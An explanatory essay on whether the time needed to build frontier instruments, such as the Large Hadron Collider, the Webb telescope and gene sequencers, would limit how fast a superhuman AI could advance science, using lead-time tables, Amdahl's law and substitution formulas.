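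Calculation can also remove errors without removing their cause. Scott and Forbes (2012), in *Mathematics for modern precision engineering*, trace this from the correction of astronomers' angular scales to modern error compensation, in which a computer subtracts a machine's known faults from its readings. An engineer can even find those faults without a better machine. He measures a straight bar, turns it over and measures again. If M is the machine's error at some point and B is the bar's, the readings are

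r₁ = M + B, r₂ = M − B

so M = (r₁ + r₂)/2. This only works for faults that repeat. If a machine is wrong by 5 micrometres in the same way every time and by another 0.2 at random, the computer can remove the 5 but not the 0.2.

A telescope can correct its own shape during use. The New Technology Telescope in Chile, finished in 1989, had a 3.5-metre mirror with much the same fault as Hubble's, also caused by a wrongly spaced part in the testing device. The mirror was thin enough to bend, so a computer could remove the error by adjusting dozens of supports behind it. Adaptive optics also cancels the blur from the atmosphere, by measuring the light from a star and reshaping a small mirror hundreds of times a second. For an 8-metre telescope in infrared light of 2.2 micrometres, this can reduce the blur from about half an arcsecond towards the diffraction limit of 0.07. The American astronomer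 Horace Babcock proposed the idea in 1953, but astronomers did not have a working system until about 1990, because it needed fast computers, sensitive detectors and mirrors that could change shape quickly.

Software can only partly make up for a flawed instrument. Between 1990 and 1993, astronomers sharpened Hubble's blurred pictures by computer, which worked well for bright planets and stars. It worked poorly for faint galaxies, because the mirror had spread their light over a wide area and much of it was lost in the background noise, where no calculation could recover it.

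The steps that would be hardest to shorten depend on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. When the Board of Longitude paid Ramsden £615, it required him to describe his engine and also to teach up to ten people to make and use one, according to *Ramsden's Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments*, an early encyclopaedia article. In 1974 the British sociologist Harry Collins reported on laboratories that had tried to copy a new type of laser. None had succeeded from published papers alone, and every successful group had been in contact with people who had already built one.

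Collins later studied a case from gravitational-wave research. Physicists in Moscow had found that sapphire crystals, a candidate material for detector mirrors, could vibrate for a very long time. For about twenty years no Western laboratory could match their measurements. A group in Glasgow succeeded in the late 1990s, after exchanging visits with the Russians. One trick was to lightly grease the thread that held the crystal, which the Russians sometimes did by rubbing it against the nose.

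A superhuman thinker might have guessed that the thread mattered, since friction there wastes energy, and could have listed twenty ways to treat it. Testing them would have taken weeks rather than twenty years. Skill can also be built into a machine, as Ramsden's engine showed by letting unskilled workers do what had taken a master's skill. Tacit skill is therefore a weaker barrier than the Glasgow case suggests when trials are cheap and quick.

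Few places can run trials on EUV mirrors. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and one of the main obstacles was matching the optics that companies such as Zeiss supply. The team knew the design of a working machine and included people who had worked on it, so it did not lack ideas.

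## How long frontier instruments take to build and what they cost

Waits as long as those for LIGO and extreme ultraviolet lithography are normal for frontier instruments, meaning those that exceed the best existing ones in resolution, sensitivity or energy. An instrument's lead time is the years from the first serious proposal to the first scientific result. The table covers two instruments scientists already use and two they are waiting for.

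| Instrument | First serious proposal | First scientific result | Lead time | Early official estimate | Outcome or latest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | 1984 | 2009 | 25 years | CHF 2.6 billion, start in 2005 | CHF 3.8 billion, start in 2008 |
| James Webb Space Telescope | 1989 | 2022 | 33 years | $0.5 billion, launch in 2007 | $9.7 billion, launch in 2021 |
| Extremely Large Telescope | 1998 | 2030 (planned) | 32 years | €1.08 billion, first light in 2024 | €1.45 billion, first light in 2029 |
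| Future Circular Collider, electron version | 2011 | Late 2040s (planned) | 35 years or more | €9 billion | About €16 billion |

The rows are hard to compare. CERN's figures for the Large Hadron Collider cover the materials for the machine but leave out staff, detectors and the main tunnel, which already existed. NASA's final figure for Webb includes staff and five years of operation. Its first figure covered only construction and was closer to a target than an estimate. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation, so they exaggerate the growth in cost.

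### The Large Hadron Collider

In 1983 CERN began building a 27-kilometre tunnel for the electron collider that later narrowly missed finding the Higgs boson. In March 1984 physicists met in Lausanne to discuss a proton collider that could replace it in the same tunnel. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) compares this to CERN's current plan, which would also put two machines in one tunnel, one after the other.

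The size of the tunnel was fixed, so the energy depended on the strength of the magnets. The formula that Anderson used for his positron, p = 0.3 × B × r, gives the field they needed. The magnets bend the protons around curves with a radius of about 2,800 metres, so a momentum of 7,000 GeV requires a field of 7,000 / (0.3 × 2,800), or 8.3 tesla. Magnets with iron cores reach about 2 tesla, and the best superconducting magnets in accelerators of the 1980s reached 4 or 5. CERN's engineers went higher by cooling the wire to 1.9 kelvin, and in April 1994 a prototype passed 8.7 tesla.

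CERN's member states agreed in 1991 that the Large Hadron Collider was the right machine to build, but did not approve it until December 1994. Congress had cancelled a larger American rival, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). The United States had already spent about $2 billion on it and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Germany and Britain held out against approving CERN's machine until the host countries, France and Switzerland, agreed to pay more. To spread the cost, the member states first approved a version with a third of the main magnets missing. Two years later, contributions from Japan, the United States and other countries let CERN return to the complete machine.

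Companies then had to make 1,232 main magnets, each 15 metres long and weighing about 35 tonnes. In 2001 CERN announced that the project would cost nearly a fifth more than planned and start about two years late. Crews lowered the first of these magnets into the tunnel in March 2005 and the last in April 2007.

Protons first circled the whole ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later a bad joint between two magnets overheated and an electric arc burned through the helium vessel. The escaping gas damaged dozens of magnets, and the collider did not restart for fourteen months. The joint had a resistance of roughly 200 billionths of an ohm, and with 8,700 amperes flowing through it, it gave off

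P = I² × R = 8,700² × 2 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 15 watts

As much heat as a refrigerator bulb gives off was enough to stop a wire in the Large Hadron Collider from superconducting. Engineers later found in the temperature records that this part of the ring had been slightly too warm during a test four days before the resulting accident. As with Hubble's mirror, a close enough look at the existing data could have prevented the damage. The collider restarted in November 2009, and the first scientific paper, based on 284 collisions, followed within days.

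### The Webb telescope

Astronomers met in Baltimore in 1989, before Hubble launched, to plan a successor with a mirror about 10 metres wide. Hubble's flaw then made it a bad time to ask for money. In 1996 a committee recommended an infrared telescope at least 4 metres across. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, urged astronomers to aim for 8 metres, but they settled on 6.5.

Webb had to be cold, because a warm telescope glows in the infrared light it is trying to detect. Its 18 mirror segments are made of beryllium, which is light and stiff but changes shape slightly as it cools to about 45 kelvin. Technicians therefore polished each segment at room temperature, cooled it in a vacuum chamber, measured how it had warped, and polished the opposite error into it. They had to measure every segment cold because calculation could not have predicted its warping to within a few tens of nanometres.

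By 2007 the ten new technologies that Webb needed had passed their main tests. In 2009 NASA committed to launching in 2014 for $5 billion, which proved far too optimistic. An independent panel concluded in 2010 that budgeting and management, not the technology, had caused the delays and rising costs. After a congressional committee voted to cancel the telescope in 2011, NASA made a new plan to launch in 2018 for $8.8 billion. An honest budget in 1996 might have avoided some of the delay, but Congress might also have refused to pay for a telescope that cost twenty times the original estimate.

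The finished Webb telescope still needed testing. In 2017 engineers kept its mirrors and instruments in a vacuum chamber in Houston for about 100 days, much of it spent cooling them and warming them again. In 2018 fasteners fell off the folded sunshield when engineers used loud noise to shake the spacecraft as a rocket launch would. Workers had also cleaned valves with the wrong solvent. Reviewers that year estimated that such mistakes had added about $600 million to the cost and a year and a half to the schedule. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, and astronomers released its first images the following July.

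### How much of the wait was thinking

The next table divides both lead times, in years, by what was holding the project up. "Thinking" covers working out what to build and how. "Agreement" covers waiting for governments and committees to decide or pay. "Physical work" covers making, moving, cooling and testing things, including prototypes. The dates are well documented, but the split within each stage is a rough judgement.

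| Stage | Years | Thinking | Agreement | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large Hadron Collider** | | | | |
| Concept, 1984–87 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Political decision and funding, 1987–96 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Design and technology, 1996–2001 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Construction, 2001–08 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Commissioning, 2008–09 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| **Webb telescope** | | | | |
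| Concept, 1989–96 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Political decision and funding, 1996–2002 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Design and technology, 2002–08 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Construction and testing, 2008–21 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Commissioning, 2021–22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

Each total could easily be wrong by five years. The stages overlapped, since CERN developed its magnets while governments were still arguing. Some of their arguments were about real technical doubts, which better analysis could have settled sooner. A flat yearly budget also lengthens construction, so some years in the last column were spent waiting for money.

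The largest doubt is whether to count building prototypes as thinking, since engineers build them mainly to learn something. Counting all the physical work of the design stage as thinking would raise the thinking time from 4 years to 8 for the collider and from 6 to 10 for Webb. That would still be less than a third of the total wait for either instrument.

### The next telescope and the next collider

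The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which 16 countries run together, is building the Extremely Large Telescope on a mountain in Chile. Its main mirror will be 39 metres wide, so its diffraction limit in infrared light will be about a fifth that of an 8-metre telescope. ESO's *The road to the ELT* traces the project to a 1998 study of a mirror up to 100 metres wide. In 2005 an international panel judged that design too risky, and ESO began again with more than 100 astronomers. It settled on 39 metres and chose the site in 2010.

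ESO's member states approved the European Extremely Large Telescope in 2012 at a cost of €1,083 million. But according to Astronomy Now's *Green light for construction of European Extremely Large Telescope*, ESO could not sign contracts worth more than €2 million until it had 90% of the money. It got round this by moving a tenth of the costs into a later phase, helped by Poland's decision to join. Construction got the go-ahead in December 2014, with first light due ten years later.

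In the ten years that followed, the date moved back by about five years. European Spaceflight's *Giant Dome Door Fitted to Europe’s Extremely Large Telescope* reports that it slipped from 2025 to 2027, a delay ESO blamed on the pandemic, and then to March 2029. ESO (2025) attributed the latest delay to harsh weather, slow technical development and equipment that failed during manufacturing. These are mostly physical problems, although a better planner would have allowed for them.

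ESO's *Facts about the ELT* now gives a budget of €1.45 billion, about a third more than the 2012 budget. Prices in the euro area rose by about 30% over that period, so much of the increase may be inflation. The telescope has therefore kept to its budget far better than Webb did.

Skai's *ELT*, a Greek news report from July 2026, says that the telescope was more than 70% complete and that its 3,500-tonne structure had turned on its axis for the first time. ESO's *Timeline* schedules the last of the 798 mirror segments for installation in 2028. The first segments were cast in January 2018, so the mirror will have taken about ten years, or one and a half segments a week. As of late November 2026, ESO still planned to start observing in 2030, according to *Европа выбирает, что построить после телескопа ELT* (2026), a Russian news report. ESO is considering what to build next and will decide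 at the end of 2028. The candidates include an array of 100 smaller telescopes.

CERN's next collider is at a much earlier stage. The Future Circular Collider would occupy a new 91-kilometre tunnel and collide electrons with positrons to make Higgs bosons in large numbers. CERN quotes Alain Blondel, one of the physicists who started the project, as dating the idea of a circular "Higgs factory" to 2011. On 22 May 2026 CERN's member states recommended it as their preferred next flagship (*CERN Council updates the European Strategy*, CERN Courier, 2026). They expect to make the final decision in 2028.

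In October 2026 CERN's director, Mark Thomson, was touring European capitals to ask for support for the Future Circular Collider. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), a Greek report based on an interview in the *Financial Times*, puts the collider's cost at €16 billion and its start in the late 2040s. It adds that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has doubted whether the project is affordable. In France, four months of public debate ended on 1 October, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Le mystère de la matière sera-t-il révélé grâce au futur collisionneur circulaire* describes people's worries about water, electricity and 16 million tonnes of excavated rock.

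If governments approve CERN's proposed collider in 2028, it will be 17 years after Blondel's proposal, and construction will take about twenty more. One reason for the wait is that CERN is still upgrading the Large Hadron Collider, which it intends to run until 2041. The tunnel accounts for about half the construction cost, according to Superinteressante.

A later proton collider in the same tunnel would be designed to reach 100 TeV, about seven times the energy of today's largest collider. Its ring would be only 3.4 times as long, so its magnets would have to be about twice as strong, and nobody has yet mass-produced such magnets. The collider would start running after 2070.

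### First versions that cost almost nothing

By contrast, the first versions of Krauss's ten tools, the ones that led to the most later Nobel prizes, were cheap. In 2025 prices, Krauss puts six of them at under $1,000 and the other four at under $10,000. Felix Bloch spent $450 on his first nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, or about $7,400 today. Ruska's first electron microscope cost about 500 Reichsmarks, or $2,800 today. The cheapest was Lawrence's first cyclotron, at $25, or $467 today.

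Lawrence found a cheaper way to accelerate particles. Giving a particle 80,000 electronvolts normally required an 80,000-volt source, which was large, expensive and prone to sparking. Lawrence saw that a charged particle in a magnetic field takes the same time to complete a circle whether it moves fast or slowly, because a faster particle follows a proportionately bigger circle. A modest voltage that reverses at the right rate can therefore push the particle twice on every lap. In January 1931 his student Stanley Livingston reached 80,000 electronvolts in a chamber about 11 centimetres wide, with less than 2,000 volts and about forty pushes.

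But Krauss's figures leave out most of what these projects used, including salaries. Krauss lists one person for the maser and a cost of $500, or $5,944 today. Townes built it with James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger over roughly three years. If that took five person-years at $100,000 each, salaries alone would have cost $500,000, more than eighty times the $5,944.

The inventors also worked in well-equipped laboratories. Lawrence's $25 did not cover the magnet, the vacuum pump or the radio oscillator, and von Laue's colleagues already had X-ray tubes. The generations of glassblowers and engineers who made such equipment possible don't appear in the accounts. Krauss puts the first centrifuge at between $1,000 and $10,000, but the only sum he names for it is a later grant to Svedberg of 25,000 Swedish crowns, about $124,000 today. One of the six cheapest "tools", Fisher's statistics, is not a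 device.

First versions also performed poorly. Ruska and Knoll's first electron microscope, in 1931, magnified less than twenty times, not as much as Leeuwenhoek's lenses. An electron microscope that can show the structure of a protein now costs several million dollars. In 1940 Lawrence needed $1.15 million from the Rockefeller Foundation for a giant cyclotron, 46,000 times what he had spent on his first one about ten years earlier. Allowing for inflation, the Large Hadron Collider cost roughly eight million times as much as that first cyclotron, but its protons have about 85 million times the energy.

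Krauss's list of the ten most productive tools favours cheap ones and could never have included LIGO, because a tool that any laboratory can copy for a few hundred dollars will contribute to far more prizes than one that exists in a single place.

Krauss is probably right that a new principle is often cheap to try. Pushing an old principle to its limit costs far more, because the easy gains have already been made. Physicists have been building bigger circular accelerators for nearly a century, and a thinker would need an idea as good as Lawrence's to do particle physics for $25 today.

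### When costs fell

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. Most of its speed came from a better machine, and it declared success in April 2003 after spending $2.7 billion in 1991 prices.

Biologists then read DNA by a method that Frederick Sanger had invented in 1977. They copied a stretch of DNA many times with a few defective letters mixed in, each of which stopped the copying wherever it landed. This produced fragments of every possible length. Sorting them by length and noting the last letter of each gave the sequence. For most of the 1990s technicians sorted the fragments in slabs of gel, which they had to pour and load by hand. By 1998 the project had finished only about a twentieth of the genome.

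That year a company led by Craig Venter announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years, using new machines that sorted the fragments automatically in thin glass tubes. The public project bought the same machines and concentrated the work in a few large centres. By the middle of 2000 the centres were producing about 1,000 letters a second, day and night. The project's definition of a finished genome also helped, because it left out about 8% of the sequence, mostly long repeats that the machines could not piece together. Biologists did not fill in those gaps until 2022.

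The price then fell much further. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has estimated what its centres would pay to sequence one human genome, leaving out the cost of developing the technology. Its estimate fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, a drop of about 180,000 times. If the price had halved every two years, as the cost of computing roughly did for decades, it would still have been about $74,000 in May 2022. Most of the fall beyond that rate came between late 2007 and late 2011, when the price dropped from about $7 million to under $8,000.

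A different principle caused this drop. Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, chemists in Cambridge, worked it out from 1997 onwards. A machine fixes millions of DNA fragments to a glass plate and copies each into a small cluster. It then adds letters that glow in four colours and carry a chemical block, so that each cluster can take only one. The machine photographs the plate, removes the blocks and repeats. Every photograph reads one letter from every cluster at once, so the output is

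letters per run = clusters × cycles

With a billion clusters and 300 cycles, a run reads 300 billion letters, or 100 times the length of the human genome. Laboratories usually read each position about 30 times to catch errors, so one run covers three people.

The first commercial machine appeared in 2006, nine years after the idea. Colliders take longer, for fairly clear reasons. A chemist can try a new reaction in a day and discard it if it fails. Investors could fund the work without the agreement of twenty governments, and hospitals and drug companies wanted to buy the result. The plate is also small, and packing more clusters onto it saves chemicals, whereas a telescope needs a bigger mirror to gather more light.

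A new camera transformed the electron microscopes that laboratories already had. Biologists freeze a protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph thousands of copies at different angles, and use a computer to combine the pictures into a three-dimensional structure. The electrons destroy the protein, so a longer exposure doesn't help, and each picture is faint and noisy. Until about 2012, most cameras turned the electrons into light before recording them, which added blur and more noise. Unless the molecule was very symmetrical, biologists could usually make out only its rough shape.

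Microscopists rate a camera by the share of the information in the beam that it preserves:

DQE = (signal-to-noise ratio recorded)² / (signal-to-noise ratio in the beam)²

The number of pictures needed is inversely proportional to the camera's detective quantum efficiency (DQE), the share of the information it keeps. If an old camera kept 10% of the information in the fine detail and a new one kept 50%, a biologist would need only a fifth as many pictures. The new cameras detected electrons directly in a thin silicon chip and were fast enough to record each exposure as a short film. The beam makes the protein drift, which smears the picture, but a computer could line up the frames to remove the smear.

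In December 2013 Yifan Cheng, David Julius and their colleagues in San Francisco published the structure of a protein that detects heat and the burn of chilli peppers, at a resolution of 0.34 nanometres. Proteins of this kind rarely form good crystals, so crystallographers had struggled with them for years. By 2020 two groups had reached about 0.12 nanometres with an easier protein, enough to see individual atoms.

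Richard Henderson, in Cambridge, calculated in 1995 that about 10,000 good pictures should be enough for a nearly atomic structure, so biologists knew for eighteen years that the method ought to work. They were waiting partly for better software, but Henderson's group and others also spent about ten years turning silicon sensors into cameras that could survive the beam. Particle physicists were already developing this kind of sensor to track the debris of collisions.

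## Whether instruments would pace a superhuman thinker

A superhuman thinker might often end up like Henderson with his frozen proteins, knowing that a method ought to work but waiting years for better equipment. The argument that it would has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing data cannot settle some open questions.
2. Calculation cannot settle them either.
3. Settling them takes instruments that nobody has built.
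4. Building those instruments takes a minimum time that no amount of thinking can remove.
5. So instruments set the pace on those questions, however good the thinker is.

When two neutron stars merge, for example, they can form an even denser star that lasts a fraction of a second before it collapses into a black hole. Physicists don't know whether neutrons survive at that density or break up into quarks. The merged star should give off gravitational waves at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 cycles per second, and the exact frequency depends on how hard the matter is to squeeze.

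### Whether old data or calculation could answer it

The detectors that recorded the 2017 neutron-star merger picked up no gravitational waves from after the stars collided. Those waves would have had high frequencies, at which the random arrival of photons in the detectors hides weak signals. To stand out, the waves would have had to be much stronger than theorists expect. A superhuman thinker could not recover a signal that faint from the recording.

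People have often been wrong about what old data contain, as Galileo's sightings of Neptune show. Karthik Duraisamy, an engineer at the University of Michigan, thinks that particle physicists are no longer short of data and that their bottleneck has shifted towards managing complexity (*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, 2025). This seems to contradict Amodei's view that they have too little data. Both could be right, since the Large Hadron Collider's records may contain signs of particles that the searches missed, but not of particles too heavy for it to make.

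Much of what scientists know is also unpublished. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that journals leave out most failed experiments and the practical knowledge of which recipes work. They cite a 2016 study in which chemists trained a program on their own failed attempts to make crystals. The program chose conditions for new vanadium compounds more successfully than experienced chemists. A thinker with access to every laboratory notebook might therefore answer questions that seem unanswerable from the published record. The premise holds for the merged neutron stars, but nobody knows how many other open questions it holds for.

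The case against calculation is weaker. Physicists know the law of the force between quarks, and lattice QCD has worked well for the muon. The method samples arrangements of the force's fields using probabilities from the theory. But in matter with many more quarks than antiquarks, such as a neutron star, the formula no longer gives proper probabilities, because some arrangements count positively and others negatively, and they almost cancel. If they cancel to one part in a million, it takes about a trillion samples for the random error, which shrinks as 1/√N for N samples, to fall below what is left. The cancellation gets exponentially worse as the simulated region grows.

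In 2005 the physicists Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved that a general solution to this "sign problem" would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Still, a superhuman thinker might find a method that works only for quarks. Physicists would then need the new detector only to check the calculation, and they could make progress in the meantime.

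### Whether it takes a new machine, and how soon

Today's detectors could answer the question if a merger happened close enough. Gravitational waves weaken in proportion to distance, so the signal from a merger at a quarter of the distance would be four times as strong. But volume grows as the cube of distance, so only one in 64 mergers would be that close. For the same reason, a detector four times as sensitive would pick up 64 times as many mergers. Existing instruments can also answer new questions when used differently, as when Perutz tilted a horse hair in his X-ray beam. Scientists can also upgrade an instrument instead of building a new one, as they did at LIGO, which made its first detection after five years of work at the same two sites.

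The fourth premise, about the minimum time, is the most disputed. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects to Amodei's list of bottlenecks because nobody can be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided. The history of vaccines supports this objection. Before 2020 the fastest new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years, so an estimate of the minimum based on past projects would have been well above one year. By Amodei's count, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. Past projects show only how much time was sufficient, so the true minimum is probably shorter, perhaps much shorter.

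Some waits are much harder to shorten. Amodei expects AI to help double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but he notes that people might not know it had worked until long afterwards. A researcher might find something in the blood that tracks ageing and measure that instead. She would still have to show that it predicts how long people live, but testing blood that hospitals stored decades ago might save her most of the wait.

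The conclusion follows for any question that meets all four premises, but it doesn't establish how long the thinker would have to wait. Two formulas can help estimate the wait.

### Amdahl's law

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a three-hour shopping trip, of which two hours are travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and his law is now usually written as

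speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that goes faster and s is how many times faster it goes. For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10. Even with instant travel, the speed-up would be only 3.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast. But they expect a better mind to need fewer and quicker tests, so they think physical work would also take less time and physical limits would only weakly constrain a superhuman thinker.

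Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, expects AI to speed up much less of the work. He divides the bottlenecks in a project into five kinds: insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and the checking that regulators and reviewers require. In his view AI mainly speeds up insight and routine labour. He guesses that these two make up 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow a speed-up of at most 10 times. He guesses 30% for commercial aviation, where companies still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets of aircraft, and this would allow at most about 1.4 times.

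Nobody has measured these shares. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how good AI systems might be but not about how hard it will be to develop particular technologies. It proposes picking one technology, making definite assumptions about the AI, and working out what would follow. A simple version of this exercise can use the rough division of the lead times of the Large Hadron Collider and the Webb telescope into thinking, agreement and physical work.

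| Years from proposal to first result | Large Hadron Collider | Webb telescope |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 25 | 33 |
| No time spent thinking | 21 | 27 |
| No time spent on thinking or agreement | 13 | 15 |
| The same, with physical work twice as fast | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Instant thinking alone would have made each project only about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the time that could be saved depends on whether governments would agree sooner and factories could work faster. A superhuman thinker could probably help with both, for instance by answering technical doubts that held up a decision or spotting the overheating joint that delayed the collider by fourteen months.

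Amdahl's law treats p and s as fixed, but a good enough thinker might change the task itself, just as somebody who plans well may need only one shopping trip where others need three. Duraisamy admits that the shares could shift once AI passed some threshold, and that his categories overlap.

### How well thinking can replace equipment

Economists use a more flexible formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights it is

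Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For research, Y is the pace of progress, K is the amount of equipment and L is the amount of thinking, with all three set to 1 today. The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. At 0 the formula becomes Y = √(KL), and progress can still grow without limit if only L grows. If ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and what remains is the most that unlimited thinking could achieve with today's equipment:

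Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

The table shows how much faster progress would be.

| ρ | 100 times as much thinking | A million times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this formula to AI research, with K as the computing power available for experiments. The question is whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI had suggested a ρ of −0.4, taken from a study of American factories, which would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Forethought reports that estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit anywhere from about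 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

Forethought thinks these estimates are too pessimistic for AI research, where ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Most of them come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed only about twofold, while AI could change the ratio of thinking to equipment by a factor of thousands or millions. Studies over longer periods find values closer to 0, perhaps because people need time to reorganise their work around whichever input has become plentiful. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best person at their company, their median guess was six times. Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same computers.

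Forethought estimates only a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion despite limited computing power. It defines a software explosion as a gain, within a year and without new hardware, equivalent to having 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

The formula is also symmetric, so it sets the same limit for unlimited equipment with today's thinkers as for unlimited thinking with today's equipment. This is awkward for anyone who uses a low ρ to argue that instruments limit thought. An astronomer who used a ρ of −1 in 1608 would have concluded that no telescope could more than double his rate of discovery, but within two years Galileo was reporting over ten times as many stars as anyone had seen. The number of stars is a crude measure of progress, but the example suggests that ρ was higher than −1 or that the two inputs should not have had equal weights in 1608.

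The limit on unlimited thinking depends heavily on the weight given to equipment. If that weight is a instead of one half, the limit becomes a^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, a weight of 0.9 gives a limit of 1.7, and a weight of 0.1 gives 100,000. Forethought uses equal weights, but nobody has measured a or ρ for physics or biology. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

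Thinking also has more of an advantage in AI research than in most science, because a computer can run any experiment in software. A laboratory that saves computing power on one question can use it on another, whereas an astronomer can't use a spare protein camera to observe neutron stars. If a question needs one particular instrument, there is no progress on it without that instrument, which corresponds to a ρ far below −1. For science as a whole, ρ should be closer to 0, because a thinker stuck on one question can move to another.

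### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field, and most of his examples are broad techniques for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR and new kinds of microscope. He therefore agrees with Krauss that tools matter most. But he thinks the supply of tools is limited by the number of talented people, and that many more such people could multiply the rate of these discoveries by ten or more.

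His first reason is that the same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. He also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier, and that successful projects often began small and poorly funded. The last reason fits Krauss's finding that first versions of important tools were cheap. The repeated successes are weaker evidence, since people who have made one discovery also get better equipment, more money and better students.

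Amodei doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them because some results cannot be worked out in advance. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

T = n × (a + b)

The length of a project is the number of rounds of experiments multiplied by the time each round takes, including both the experiment itself and the time people spend planning and interpreting it. A project with 20 rounds, each with six weeks of thinking and two weeks of growing cells, takes 160 weeks, or about three years. Instant thinking would cut this to 40 weeks. If better choices also halved the number of rounds, the project would take 20 weeks, making it eight times as fast. If the experiment in each round is instead a year-long study of mice, the same improvements make the project only 2.2 times as fast. Amodei's forecast is thus more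 plausible for work on cells than for work on ageing, unless researchers can replace the slow experiments with quick ones, which he expects them to do to some extent.

*A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, a Substack essay by cpwalker, reports that by February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident of having his "country of geniuses" within ten years. It argues that even very capable AI would not keep discovery accelerating unless institutions also changed, for instance by getting scientists to share data and report failures. It draws on Mokyr's account of how science and technology came to advance each other. This would matter less to a company that ran its own laboratories and kept its own records, but even that company would learn little from other people's unpublished failures.

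Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. They argue that AI is a normal technology, whose effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that every stage has a speed limit, from inventing a method to building products and reorganising work around them. He says AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, citing self-driving cars, which took decades.

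Learning by doing matters for instruments. Ruska's electron microscope became useful only after years of trials on real specimens. But a superhuman thinker could run such trials in a few laboratories, without waiting for millions of customers, so slow adoption would delay the benefits of a discovery much more than the discovery itself.

### Instruments that AI designed

Thinking could speed up building most directly by producing better designs. Mario Krenn, a physicist in Germany, has worked on this for about a decade. His early program Melvin searched for new ways to combine lasers, mirrors and similar parts into quantum experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), he imagines a space of all possible physics experiments, where "at some random location there's a fantastic new microscope or gravitational wave detector".

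Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched part of that space. With ten optical parts there are more than 100 million possible layouts, too many to test one by one, so they simulated a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. A computer could adjust the strength of each laser, the distances between parts and how much light each mirror let through. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so adjusting these numbers can also change the layout. The computer started from thousands of random settings, improved them in small steps, and removed parts that made no difference.

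The search found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. To make the comparison fair, Krenn and colleagues had first used a computer to find the best settings for Voyager. Their best design for merged neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager at the relevant frequencies. Since the number of detectable events grows as the cube of sensitivity, it should detect about 69 times as many.

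The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or two months on a thousand processors. Krenn and colleagues then worked out why some of the designs did well. Most of the designs they studied feed light into the two arms separately instead of splitting one beam between them. One such design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

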